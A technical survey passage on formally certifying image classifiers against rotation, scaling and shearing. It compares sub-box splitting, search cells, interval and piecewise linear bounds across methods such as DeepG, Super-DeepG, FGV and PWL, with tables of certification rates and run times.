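| Range of the turn | Black | Grey | Border pixels repeated | Mirror image | Opposite side of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 2.5° | 34 | 33 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 0° to 5° | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

They attribute the lower rates for black and grey padding to stark borders, which make the pictures unlike those the network was trained on. Looser pixel bounds at the border could also lower the rates, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. But grey padding should reduce the contrast at the border of most photographs, and they certified no more pictures with grey than with black, which suggests that contrast is not the main cause. On a benchmark of traffic signs, they certified no pictures with either black or mirror-image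 padding.

### Other interpolation rules

Balunović and colleagues state that their approach also applies to other interpolation methods, but they use only bilinear interpolation, as do Batten, Cohen, Durand and their colleagues. But the Lipschitz correction requires the pixel value to change at a bounded rate. Rounding to the nearest pixel, as Pei and colleagues do, breaks this requirement because the value jumps whenever the preimage passes the midpoint between two pixels, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

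Bicubic interpolation, which computes each value from 16 pixels instead of 4, would meet the requirement. It has no kinks, so the loss at cell borders would shrink faster as the preimage's path gets shorter. However, it contains products of higher degree and can produce values outside the range of the surrounding pixels. The rule that a slope lies between two pixel differences would no longer hold, so a verifier would need new formulas for the gradient bounds.

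## Splitting the parameter range

Kinks and product terms cause less error when the preimage travels a shorter distance. All the methods described so far shorten the path by cutting the parameter box into sub-boxes and treating each one separately. DeepG and Super-DeepG then cut each sub-box again into search cells when they look for the largest violation. Researchers call both operations splitting, and Cohen and colleagues use "sub-interval" for the parts produced by either one, but the two operations differ in how much computation they need and which error they reduce.

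### Sub-boxes and search cells

For every new sub-box, the bounds for each pixel must be fitted and corrected again, and the network verifier must be run again. The range from 0 to π/4 in the running example is a sub-box, because Balunović and colleagues start with a range from 0 to π/2 and cut it in half.

A search cell takes much less computation because it needs only one evaluation of the violation function and one set of gradient bounds, with no new fit and no run of the network verifier. However, search cells only determine how far the program has to shift a candidate bound, and do not change its slope. Even with infinitely many cells, a straight line below a curve leaves a gap wherever the curve bends away from it.

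For a pixel with the value 0.25 + 0.5θ², where θ is between 0 and 1, the best linear lower bound is on average 0.042 below the pixel value. Using more search cells cannot reduce this gap, but splitting the range into two sub-boxes gives each half its own line and reduces the average gap to 0.010.

For a single parameter, splitting the range into more sub-boxes does not increase the total number of search cells. Super-DeepG needs L·w/(2ε) cells in a sub-box of width w to meet the tolerance ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A range of length R contains R/w sub-boxes, so the total is L·R/(2ε), whatever the width. With L = 29 and ε = 0.001, rotations of up to 30 degrees either way need about 15,200 cells, whether the program cuts the range into 10 or 60 sub-boxes. Narrower sub-boxes take more computation because they require more fits and verifier runs.

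Certifying every sub-box certifies the whole parameter box, because any allowed κ lies in at least one sub-box, and the certificate for that sub-box guarantees the correct label at κ. The verifier can use different bounds in each sub-box, since each certificate depends only on the bounds for its own sub-box.

A picture is certified only if the verifier succeeds on every sub-box. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher et al., 2021) splits rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 sub-boxes. On MNIST digits, the verifier succeeded on 82.1% of the sub-boxes but certified only 15% of the pictures. If the failures were independent, it would have certified almost none, since 0.821²⁰⁰ is about 10⁻¹⁷. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain pictures, and probably at certain angles.

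### How fast the bounds tighten

The number of sub-boxes a method needs depends on how quickly its bounds tighten as w shrinks. With one parameter, if the pixel value rises with a slope of about S throughout the sub-box, it changes by about S·w. An interval bound has to contain this whole change, so its width is at least about S·w.

A linear bound can follow the slope and loses only what comes from the curve's bending. Let M be the largest size of the second derivative of the pixel value function p on the sub-box, and let ℓ be the line through the curve at two angles a and b. The standard formula for the interpolation error is

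p(θ) − ℓ(θ) = ½ · p″(ξ) · (θ − a)(θ − b),

where ξ is some angle in the sub-box. If a and b lie at a distance of w/(2√2) on either side of the centre, the product (θ − a)(θ − b) is never larger than w²/8 in size. The curve therefore stays within Mw²/16 of the line, above or below. Lowering the line by Mw²/16 makes it a sound lower bound that is never more than **Mw²/8** below the curve.

This derivation fails at a kink, where the second derivative does not exist. Suppose the curve consists of two straight pieces that meet at a peak, a distance t from the left end, and that their slopes differ by J. The best lower line joins the two ends of the curve and passes below the peak by J·t(w − t)/w. This gap is largest when the peak is in the middle, where it equals **Jw/4**.

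As an example of these formulas, the table gives the distances between the lower and upper bounds for a preimage 10 pixel spacings from the centre of the picture, moving under rotation along a path short enough to treat as straight. In the second and third columns, the preimage moves diagonally through the middle of an interpolation cell with one white corner and three black ones. In the last column, it crosses a white line one pixel wide at a right angle, so the slope jumps by 20 per radian.

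| Width of the sub-box | Interval bound | Linear bounds, no kink | Linear bounds, kink in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 1° | 0.12 | 0.0038 | 0.087 |
| 0.1° | 0.012 | 0.000038 | 0.0087 |

For a pixel with a kink, linear bounds tighten no faster than interval bounds as the sub-box shrinks. But a sub-box a tenth as wide contains roughly a tenth as many kinks across the picture, so the total looseness from kinks falls about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for interval bounds. Halving the total looseness takes about 1.4 times as many sub-boxes with linear bounds and twice as many with intervals.

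Narrower sub-boxes also help the network verifier, because its approximations are tighter when it starts from a smaller region. Search cells help the verifier only by slightly tightening the pixel bounds.

### Width and search cells in Super-DeepG

These formulas suggest that width should matter much more than the number of search cells per sub-box, N, once the correction is reasonably small. Cohen and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, are consistent with this.

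| Width of the sub-box | N | Samples | Certified | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 14,500 | 1,000 | 86% | 1.14 |
| 1° | 14,500 | 1,000 | 98% | 8.54 |
| 1° | 250 | 10 | 98% | 0.40 |

The first two rows differ only in width. Using six times as many sub-boxes raises the certified rate by 12 percentage points and takes about 7.5 times as long. The last row uses far fewer search cells and samples, which saves nearly all of that time without losing any certificates. It uses 15,000 search cells for the whole range, about a tenth as many as the first row, and certifies more pictures.

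The 98% rate equals the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly without rotation, so no setting could exceed it. The last two rows therefore cannot show whether a larger N would help elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues also varied N from 250 to 25,000 and compared its effect with that of narrower sub-boxes. Larger values of N improved the results only marginally and took longer to run.

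This is because the correction is already small. Even with the largest observed Lipschitz constant, L = 29, the correction L·w/(2N) is only 0.006 for a 6-degree sub-box with N = 250, so raising N to 25,000 can tighten a bound by at most about 0.006. In the example with the white line, reducing the width from 6 degrees to 1 brings the bounds closer together by 0.43. Adding search cells helps more when the correction is large. In DeepG's convergence experiment, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the certified rate by more than 40 percentage points.

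### FGV with very narrow sub-boxes

FGV makes up for its loose interval bounds with very many narrow sub-boxes. Whether this is a good exchange depends on the network.

Yang and colleagues train their networks for this kind of verification. At each training step, they choose a random parameter value, place a small interval around it, compute the pixel intervals with FGV and carry them through the network. The training penalises the worst class scores that these pixel intervals allow. For rotations of MNIST digits, the parameter intervals in training are half a degree wide, and FGV later uses quarter-degree sub-boxes. According to Yang and colleagues, much narrower sub-boxes bring diminishing returns.

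On these networks, Cohen and colleagues adjusted the width of Super-DeepG's sub-boxes until it certified about as many pictures as FGV, then compared the two methods' times. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For scaling and shearing, the widths are differences in the scale or shearing factor.

| Data and range | FGV: width, certified, seconds | Super-DeepG: width, certified, seconds |
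|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.25°, 94.2%, 0.0020 | 2°, 94.3%, 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 0.0002°, 63.2%, 1.04 | 0.0125°, 63.1%, 0.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing up to 2% | 0.00002, 18.7%, 0.17 | 0.001, 19.4%, 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling up to 2% | 0.00002, 15.2%, 0.16 | 0.001, 15.9%, 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 0.001°, 13.1%, 0.79 | 0.08°, 13.0%, 1.28 |

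Super-DeepG can use sub-boxes 8 to 80 times as wide as FGV's. On MNIST, FGV is still 85 times faster, because computing linear bounds takes more time than the wider sub-boxes save. On CIFAR-10 the two are about equally fast, although FGV processes 100,000 sub-boxes per picture and Super-DeepG only 1,600. On Tiny ImageNet, FGV is about three times faster for shearing and scaling and about 1.6 times faster for rotation.

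The results are very different on networks that were not trained for FGV. For rotations of CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 10 degrees, FGV certified 6% of the pictures with sub-boxes 0.002 degrees wide and 19% with sub-boxes 0.0002 degrees wide. The rate reached 23% at 0.00002 degrees and was the same at 0.000002 degrees, which required ten million sub-boxes and 443 seconds per picture. Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.90 seconds with 20 sub-boxes of one degree. The next table gives FGV's best rate in each test, with the widest sub-boxes that achieved it.

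| Data and range | FGV: width, certified, seconds | Super-DeepG: width, certified, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0025°, 70%, 2.81 | 1°, 98%, 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 0.00002°, 23%, 44.40 | 1°, 65%, 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 0.0000005, 24%, 2.02 | 0.01, 75%, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 0.00000025, 23%, 7.54 | 0.02, 69%, 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 0.0002°, 10%, about 10 | 0.02°, 18%, 3.73 |
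| Tiny ImageNet, scaling up to 2% | 0.0000007, 35%, 12.96 | 0.0002, 36%, 4.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shearing up to 2% | 0.000001, 47%, 8.96 | 0.0003, 48%, 3.16 |

For scaling and shearing on Tiny ImageNet, FGV comes within a percentage point of Super-DeepG but takes about three times as long. For rotation, FGV ran out of memory at the next smaller width, so 10% may not be its limit. Only the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rows show FGV levelling off far below Super-DeepG.

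### Why the rate might stop rising

Cohen and colleagues don't explain the plateau, so the explanations here are inferred. The most obvious candidate is that intervals widen as they pass through the network. Interval arithmetic treats each unit's inputs as independent, so a layer can multiply the widths by the sum of a unit's absolute weights. If each of the CIFAR-10 network's five layers multiplied them by 20, the total factor would be 3.2 million.

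The way a network is trained strongly affects how many pictures can be certified. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and ran FGV on all of them for rotations of up to 10 degrees. FGV certified 63.2% of the pictures for the network trained with their own method. The rate was 38.8% for a network trained with added rotations and PGD, which deliberately alters pictures to mislead the network. It was 0.04% for the network trained with added rotations alone, although that network was the most accurate on unrotated pictures.

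Growth inside the network can explain why FGV needs very narrow sub-boxes, but not why its certification rate stops rising. If a network labels a picture correctly at every κ in a closed parameter box, its margin over the nearest rival class has a minimum m > 0. Interval arithmetic gives class scores whose widths are at most A·w for some constant A, which may be large. So in exact arithmetic, FGV must certify the picture once w is well below m/A. Super-DeepG's certificates show that at least 65 of the 100 CIFAR-10 pictures are robust in this sense, so FGV should eventually certify at least 42 more. It would be a strange coincidence if making the sub-boxes ten times narrower added none of them. For scaling, FGV's rate stayed at 24% even when the sub-boxes became a hundred times narrower.

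The intervals at the plateau are also extremely narrow, so the network verifier's input is very close to a single picture. Based on the pixel widths that Yang and colleagues report for rotations of CIFAR-10 pictures, the average interval at 0.000002 degrees should be about 0.0000005 wide, roughly a seven-thousandth of one grey level in an 8-bit image.

Rounding may affect the CIFAR-10 results. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, and the narrowest sub-boxes are about twice that wide in degrees. But the MNIST rate stayed at 70% for sub-boxes between 0.0025 and 0.00025 degrees wide, where rounding should be negligible.

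The remaining possible causes do not depend on the width. For example, FGV and the network might use slightly different conventions for coordinates, padding or the scaling of pixel values. Running the network on single pictures rotated by FGV's own code would test this. If it misclassified many of them, the plateau would come from the set-up of the experiment. Until someone settles the question, the plateau is weak evidence for a fundamental limit of interval bounds. The evidence about the amount of computation is better, but it comes from the same set-up, so the same fault would affect it.

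### Reusing proofs between sub-boxes

Neighbouring sub-boxes contain very similar pictures, but the network verifier normally starts from scratch for each one. Fischer and colleagues avoid some of this repeated work. The verifier computes a region of possible values after every layer. If the region for a new sub-box lies inside one already shown to lead to the correct label, their method skips the remaining layers.

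They prepare such regions, which they call templates, in advance. For rotation, the procedure is:

1. Divide the range of angles into m equal parts and rotate the picture to the middle of each part.
2. Allow every pixel of the rotated picture to change by up to ε, and search for a large ε at which the verifier still proves the correct label.
3. Carry this region to a chosen layer and enclose it in a box, with one interval for each unit.
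4. Shrink the box, if necessary, until the verifier can prove that every point in it leads to the correct label.

For each sub-box, the verifier computes the region at the chosen layer and checks whether it fits into a template, which takes only two comparisons per unit. If the region does not fit, the verifier continues to the output as usual, so the method loses no certificates. The method is sound because the verifier has proved the label for the entire template.

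Regions can fit inside a template even when the original sets of pictures do not overlap. Fischer and colleagues suggest this happens because networks tend to map similar pictures to increasingly similar values from layer to layer, and because the verifier's regions become looser as they pass through the network.

The method was tested with interval bounds for the pixels on 100 MNIST digits and a network with seven layers of 200 units. The parameter box combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with changes of up to 10% in contrast and 1% in brightness.

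| Parts of the rotation range | Certified | Seconds without reuse | Seconds with reuse | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 91% | 9.29 | 3.81 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 93% | 20.64 | 7.48 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.9 |

Reuse saves more time as the parts get narrower, because one template then fits more sub-boxes. With 10 parts, 94.9% of the sub-boxes fitted the single template. Without reuse, the time rises almost thirteenfold while the number of parts rises only 2.5-fold, so the program may also have split the ranges of contrast and brightness.

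The gain was smaller for the wide range of rotations, up to 40 degrees either way. One template matched 38.0% of the 200 sub-boxes and three matched 58.5%, which reduced the time from 11.79 to 8.34 seconds. A picture rotated by 40 degrees differs too much from the upright one for a single template to cover both.

The benefit of reuse for DeepG or Super-DeepG is uncertain because their test networks are convolutional. Each unit in an early convolutional layer reads only a small patch of the picture, so changes spread more slowly through the network. Fischer and colleagues expect matches only in the later layers of such networks, after most of the work is done. Reuse also doesn't speed up the computation of the pixel bounds, so it helps most when the network verifier takes most of the time.

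Implicit input splitting, a refinement in Semantify-NN, is another attempt to reduce the computation that splitting requires. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) claims that it adds little computation compared with existing refinement techniques.

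## Bounds made of several linear pieces

Every additional sub-box requires another run of the network verifier, and with a precise verifier one run can take many minutes. PWL, the piecewise linear method of Batten and colleagues, can leave the parameter range whole and let the bounds bend instead. For each pixel value function p it looks for several linear functions on each side, so that

max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) ≤ p(κ) ≤ min over j of (w′ⱼ·κ + b′ⱼ) for every κ in the parameter box,

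where j runs from 1 to q. With q = 1 these are DeepG's linear bounds.

The lower bound is a maximum and the upper bound a minimum so that the enclosure is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The maximum of several functions lies below p exactly when each of them does, so a verifier can treat the q pieces as q linear constraints that all hold over the whole box. If the bound could bend both up and down, the verifier would have to determine which part of the box κ lies in before choosing a piece, which would mean splitting the range again.

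### Fitting the pieces

As in DeepG, the fit starts from N sampled parameter values. Ideally, a program would choose all the pieces of the lower bound together:

minimise (1/N) · Σ (p(κᵢ) − max over j of (wⱼ·κᵢ + bⱼ)),
subject to wⱼ·κᵢ + bⱼ ≤ p(κᵢ) for every piece j and every sample i.

The constraints are linear, but the objective is not, because only the highest piece counts at each sample, and which piece is highest depends on the unknown slopes and heights. Minimising the gap here means maximising an average of maxima, which can have many local optima, so a linear programming solver cannot handle it directly.

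PWL avoids this by assigning the samples to pieces in advance. It divides the box into subdomains B₁, …, B_q and solves a separate linear program for each piece:

minimise (1/N) · Σ (p(κᵢ) − wⱼ·κᵢ − bⱼ) over the samples in Bⱼ,
subject to wⱼ·κᵢ + bⱼ ≤ p(κᵢ) for all N samples.

The objective covers only the piece's own subdomain, but the constraints cover every sample, because the verifier applies the piece everywhere. Suppose a pixel value rises from 0 at θ = 1 to 1 at θ = 2 and falls back to 0 at θ = 3. The line θ − 1 matches the rising stretch exactly, but as a lower bound it would require a value of at least 2 at θ = 3, which excludes the real picture and every other possible picture.

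Proposition 1 of Batten and colleagues compares the separate programs with the joint one. If β* is the smallest average gap in the joint problem and βⱼ* is the optimal value of program j, then

β₁* + … + β_q* ≥ β*

for any choice of subdomains, and for some choice the two sides are equal. The inequality holds because the separately fitted pieces also satisfy the constraints of the joint problem, so they cannot beat its optimum. To get equality, take the jointly optimal pieces and let each subdomain consist of the samples where one piece is highest. The separate programs then do equally well. Fixing the subdomains therefore loses precision only if they are badly chosen. The proposition doesn't give the right choice or limit the loss from a wrong one, and Batten and colleagues leave the size of that loss to future work.

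PWL uses a heuristic to choose where to split a two-piece bound. It first fits one line above the curve and one below it. It then splits the range for the lower bound at the sample furthest below the upper line, and the range for the upper bound at the sample furthest above the lower line.

For pixel (5, 1) of the handwritten digit, the single lower line for the five samples was 1.07 − 0.90φ, and the sample furthest above it is at φ = 0.4. The first piece of the upper bound is therefore fitted to the samples up to 0.4, and the second to those from 0.4 on. Solving the two linear programs gives 1.02 − 0.25φ for the first piece, the same as the old upper line, and 1.665 − 1.75φ for the second.

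| Angle φ | Pixel value | 1.02 − 0.25φ | 1.665 − 1.75φ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 1.490 | 0.995 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 1.315 | 0.970 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.920 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.895 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.845 | 0.440 | 0.440 |

The average gap above the samples falls from 0.105 to 0.003. No other pair of lines gives a smaller average gap on these five samples, so the rule of thumb finds the joint optimum here. The two pieces meet at φ = 0.43, where the pixel value has its first kink.

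A second piece would not tighten the lower bound here. The lower line already passes through the first and last samples, and a convex bound that stays below two points can't rise above the straight line between them. A curve with one bend generally benefits from a second piece on only one side, and PWL as published gives two pieces to only one of the two bounds. For this pixel, the average distance between the candidate bounds still falls by about half, from 0.20 to 0.095.

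With a single transformation parameter, a program could try every possible cut. For 1,000 samples and 784 pixels, doing this for one bound per pixel would require solving about 1.6 million small linear programs per picture. Batten and colleagues consider finding the best cut infeasible.

### One correction for all the pieces

The pieces respect the samples but may still cross the curve between them. For a piecewise lower bound, the violation function is

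f(κ) = max over j of (wⱼ·κ + bⱼ) − p(κ),

and PWL lowers all the pieces by the same amount, an upper bound on the maximum of f.

The search for this amount takes about as long as it does for a single line. At any κ only the highest piece matters, because if it lies below the curve, the others do too. PWL therefore splits the range at the points where the pieces intersect and examines each piece only on the part where it is highest. Each search covers less of the range and can use a gradient bound for that part alone. The Lipschitz argument already allows for kinks, so it still holds where two pieces meet.

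Shifting every piece by the same amount keeps the bound sound. Suppose the first piece violates the curve by at most 0.01 where it is the higher piece, and the second by at most 0.05 where it is the higher piece. Lowering them by 0.01 and 0.05 respectively might not be enough, because the first piece may run just under the second where the second is higher, and so also be almost 0.05 too high there. Lowering both by 0.05 is safe. A program could shift the pieces separately if it searched the whole box for each one, which would sometimes give tighter bounds but take longer.

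### Bends that convexity cannot follow

Additional pieces help much less when the curve has many bends. Suppose a picture of alternating white and black vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways. As a pixel's preimage moves along a row from one white pixel to another, the pixel's value zigzags between 1 and 0. A sound lower bound cannot exceed 0 at a black pixel, so a convex one cannot exceed 0 anywhere between the first black pixel and the last. Additional pieces can therefore help only at the two ends of the path. The table gives the smallest possible average gap between the curve and a lower bound.

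| Black pixels crossed | One line | Two pieces | Any number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

With one black pixel, the curve is a V and two pieces match it exactly. With five black pixels, two pieces remove only a tenth of the gap. The upper bound does not improve in any row because both ends of the path are white, so it has to stay at 1 or above throughout. This leaves an average gap of 0.50 between the upper bound and the curve.

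As q grows, the best piecewise bounds approach the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it, but they can never be tighter than this hull. Sub-boxes avoid this limit because cutting the striped path at every pixel leaves only straight stretches, where single lines match the curve exactly from above and below. Even for the V, two sub-boxes close the gap on both sides, while two pieces leave the gap above the curve.

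Batten and colleagues measured this effect on images by comparing the area between the bounds with and without a second piece. For rotation, the relative advantage of two pieces grew up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it peaked at a magnification of 1.25 and then declined. Shearing and translation followed a similar pattern. They attribute the decline to the growing number of bends, which forces the slopes of the two pieces closer together. The total area also grows with the size of the transformation, so even a smaller relative advantage can remove a considerable amount of it.

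Durand and colleagues rebuilt PWL with two pieces for both the upper and the lower bound. For rotations of 5 degrees, this and their other changes reduced the area by about 1% or less. At 20 degrees, the reduction was 5.6% on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10. These results fit the example of pixel (5, 1), where extra pieces could tighten only one of the two bounds. Over a wider range, more pixel curves bend both ways.

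### Certified pictures with two pieces

In their main experiment, Batten and colleagues use 50 random MNIST digits and three networks from a 2020 verification competition. Two are fully connected, with two and six layers of 256 units each, and the third has two convolutional layers. For each picture, they compute one set of bounds for the whole parameter range and run VENUS once, for at most 30 minutes. VENUS uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables represent whether each network unit is switched on. Given enough time, VENUS either proves the label for the entire enclosure or finds a picture in it that the network misclassifies.

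In the table, R stands for rotation in degrees, Sh for shearing, Sc for scaling and T for translation. Each pair of numbers gives the result for single-line bounds, then for two-piece bounds.

| Network | Transformation | Certified (%) | Counterexample found (%) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | R(5) | 26, 28 | 74, 72 | 0.7, 3.7 |
| Two layers | Sh(0.2) | 20, 26 | 80, 74 | 1.2, 12 |
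| Two layers | Sc(1.1) | 24, 24 | 76, 76 | 1.1, 51 |
| Two layers | T(0.1) | 16, 16 | 84, 84 | 11, 54 |
| Six layers | R(15) | 0, 2 | 12, 32 | 1,602, 1,253 |
| Six layers | Sh(0.5) | 0, 0 | 16, 68 | 1,591, 778 |
| Six layers | Sc(1.3) | 0, 0 | 24, 78 | 1,404, 727 |
| Six layers | T(0.2) | 0, 2 | 26, 74 | 1,397, 648 |
| Convolutional | R(10) | 20, 48 | 2, 0 | 1,447, 1,044 |
| Convolutional | Sh(0.2) | 18, 50 | 0, 0 | 1,548, 1,044 |
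| Convolutional | Sc(1.3) | 0, 10 | 4, 4 | 1,750, 1,663 |
| Convolutional | T(0.15) | 0, 32 | 2, 0 | 1,767, 1,397 |

The gains on the convolutional network are large. The number of certified digits rises from 10 to 24 for rotation and from none to 16 for translation. With single lines, VENUS rarely found a counterexample for this network and left most pictures undecided after 30 minutes, so a longer limit might have narrowed the difference. The experiment shows that the second piece lets VENUS finish more proofs in a given time. The additional constraints enlarge the problem, but VENUS still needed less time on average, which Batten and colleagues attribute to the tighter bounds.

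On the two-layer network, the second piece added one certified digit for rotation, three for shearing and none for scaling or translation, and it made every test slower. Batten and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to the size of the transformations. This network is the least robust of the three, so they could test only very small transformations on it, and under these the pixel curves are nearly straight. They also argue that the advantage of tighter bounds compounds with each layer, so a two-layer network benefits little.

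For the six-layer network, VENUS certified almost nothing, but it found far more counterexamples with two pieces. Tightening an enclosure mostly removes pictures from it, so the increase must come from faster searches, more of which finished in time.

Some of these counterexamples cannot be real rotated or sheared digits, although the paper calls them valid. With single lines, VENUS settled all 50 digits for the two-layer network under rotation, certifying 13 and finding counterexamples for 37. With two pieces it certified 14. If both tests used the same 50 digits, VENUS proved at least one of those 37 safe with two pieces, so its counterexample must have been a surplus picture in the looser single-line enclosure. For shearing there were at least three such digits. The counterexample counts for the six-layer network may also include surplus pictures, so they do not measure how often real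 transformations make it misclassify digits.

The second piece also raises the certified rate only slightly when the range is already split. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees, split into ten sub-boxes, two pieces raised the rate from 90.8% to 92.9%. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, split into four sub-boxes, they raised it from 65.0% to 66.0%. Batten and colleagues attribute the small differences to the small size of the sub-boxes. VENUS finished sooner with two pieces, taking 28.3 seconds instead of 37.9 on MNIST and 204.9 instead of 239.5 on CIFAR-10.

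### One run on a wide range or many on narrow ones

Batten and colleagues argue against splitting the range to gain precision with a verifier like VENUS. They call repeating the work for every sub-box "extremely expensive", whereas a second linear piece adds only small linear programs.

Cohen and colleagues instead use single lines. Their method, Super-DeepG, passes these to CROWN, a verifier that carries linear bounds through the network and is much faster than VENUS but less precise. CROWN's speed lets them use many narrow sub-boxes. The table below shows their comparison for rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30 degrees either way, counting only the 98 digits that the network classifies correctly without rotation. The row for single lines with VENUS comes from Batten and colleagues.

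| Method | Width of the sub-boxes | Certified, of 98 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWL, two pieces with VENUS | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Single lines with VENUS | 6° | 89 | 37.9 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 1.14 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

At equal width, PWL certifies five more digits than Super-DeepG. Single linear bounds with VENUS already certify three more than Super-DeepG, so the second piece adds only two. With one-degree sub-boxes, Super-DeepG certifies all 98 digits in a seventieth of PWL's time.

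Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL because it depends on a mixed-integer verifier, so they took its figures from the PWL paper. The times therefore come from different machines, and PWL ran without a graphics processor. The times may also cover different work. When Durand and colleagues ran PWL on a laptop, building the bounds for a 5-degree rotation took 87.6 seconds per MNIST digit, compared with 7.0 seconds for their own version, so the 28.3 seconds may include only the time that VENUS needed.

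The widths of the sub-problems are also uncertain. Batten and colleagues report ten sub-problems of 3 degrees each, which would cover only half of a range from −30 to 30 degrees. The 6 degrees that Cohen and colleagues list would cover the full range and match DeepG's settings, so the 3 is probably an error. If it is not, PWL solved an easier problem than the table suggests.

The disagreement depends mainly on how long one verifier run takes. Super-DeepG spends less than 0.01 seconds on each one-degree sub-box, including the bounds, while PWL takes almost 3 seconds for each of its wider ones. At Super-DeepG's speed, dividing the range into 60 parts takes little time and leaves little for a second piece to improve. If one run takes 20 minutes, as many did on the convolutional network, 60 runs could take most of a day, although narrower sub-boxes would probably shorten each one.

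The two approaches are also hard to combine. CROWN, like DeepPoly, works with one lower and one upper linear bound per quantity, so it cannot directly use a second piece. Durand and colleagues chose VENUS because it was the only available verifier that supported piecewise bounds in a complete proof, and they still had to adapt it. Their paper builds on PWL and shares two authors with it, yet they describe splitting as the usual remedy for large transformations.

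The evidence from this one MNIST test favours narrow sub-boxes, but the test used only one transformation parameter and a small network that PGD training had made easier to verify. Cohen and colleagues did not run Super-DeepG on the competition networks, where PWL's second piece made the largest difference. Running it on those networks with narrow sub-boxes would show whether CROWN can match VENUS when networks are harder to certify.

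## Several transformations at once, and changes of camera angle

Most of the tests so far varied a single transformation parameter. But a camera can tilt, move closer and change its exposure between two shots, so a user may want one certificate that covers rotation, scaling and brightness together.

### Hyperplanes and interactions

With d parameters, the pixel value function has d inputs, and each of DeepG's bounds is a hyperplane

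w₁κ₁ + … + w_dκ_d + b,

with a separate slope for each parameter. DeepG fits and corrects the hyperplane in the same way as a line. Batten and colleagues define PWL's bounds for several parameters too, with several hyperplanes on each side.

A change in brightness illustrates why the slopes matter. Suppose brightness varies by up to 0.01 either way. Interval bounds let each of an MNIST picture's 784 pixels change by that much independently, so the output of a network unit that adds half the pixels and subtracts the other half could vary by up to 7.84 either way. But all the pixels actually brighten together. The best hyperplanes have slope 1 in the brightness parameter for every pixel, so the change cancels exactly in the unit's output.

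How much an extra parameter loosens the bounds depends on whether it interacts with the others. If the pixel value is a function of one parameter plus a function of another, the best hyperplane is the sum of the best lines for each, and its average gap is the sum of theirs.

Parameters that move the preimage usually interact. Under rotation alone, the preimage follows an arc. If the scale varies as well, it can be anywhere in a two-dimensional patch. For a pixel 10 spacings from the centre, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5% produce a patch of about 1.7 by 1 spacings, which usually overlaps several interpolation cells. Within each cell, the product of the two coordinates then has its full effect on the pixel value. The checkerboard cell was the extreme case. Its value is linear in either shift alone, but the best bounding planes for both shifts together are 1 apart.

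Contrast interacts with every parameter that moves the preimage, because it multiplies the interpolated value. If the contrast factor varies over a range of width 0.1 while the interpolated value rises steadily by 0.5 across the sub-box, their product alone leaves an average gap of 0.025 between the best lower and upper hyperplanes.

The loss in whole-function bounds depends on how far the pixel value function is from linear over the whole box, not on the number of operations. A method that bounds operations one by one, by contrast, loses precision at each step. If a program rotates a picture twice, by up to 5 degrees each time, such a method has to handle two sines, two cosines and extra products. But the pixel value depends only on the sum of the two angles, so the best hyperplane is the best line for a single rotation of up to 10 degrees.

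### How the work multiplies

Super-DeepG fits its bounds by enumeration, and Cohen and colleagues extend this to d parameters. They prove that at least one optimal hyperplane passes through d + 1 samples that determine it uniquely. The program therefore goes through every choice of d + 1 samples:

1. It subtracts one sample's equation from the others, which eliminates b.
2. It solves the remaining d equations for the d slopes, and then recovers b.
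3. It discards the hyperplane if it passes above any other sample.
4. Of the hyperplanes that remain, it keeps the one with the smallest average gap.

The number of choices grows quickly with both the number of samples P and the number of parameters. The number of cells searched to compute the correction grows faster still, because a grid with N cells along each of d parameters has Nᵈ cells. The table uses N = 250, which was enough for rotations of MNIST digits in one-degree sub-boxes.

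| Parameters | Choices of samples, P = 10 | Choices of samples, P = 1,000 | Search cells | Sub-boxes, 10 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 499,500 | 250 | 10 |
| 2 | 120 | 166 million | 62,500 | 100 |
| 3 | 210 | 41 billion | 15.6 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 252 | 8.3 trillion | 3.9 billion | 10,000 |

A box with four parameters has 16 corners, so ten samples can't include one near each corner, and the fitted slopes may be poor. Cohen and colleagues do not consider the enumeration a bottleneck, since a few samples were enough in their experiments, but those experiments had only one parameter.

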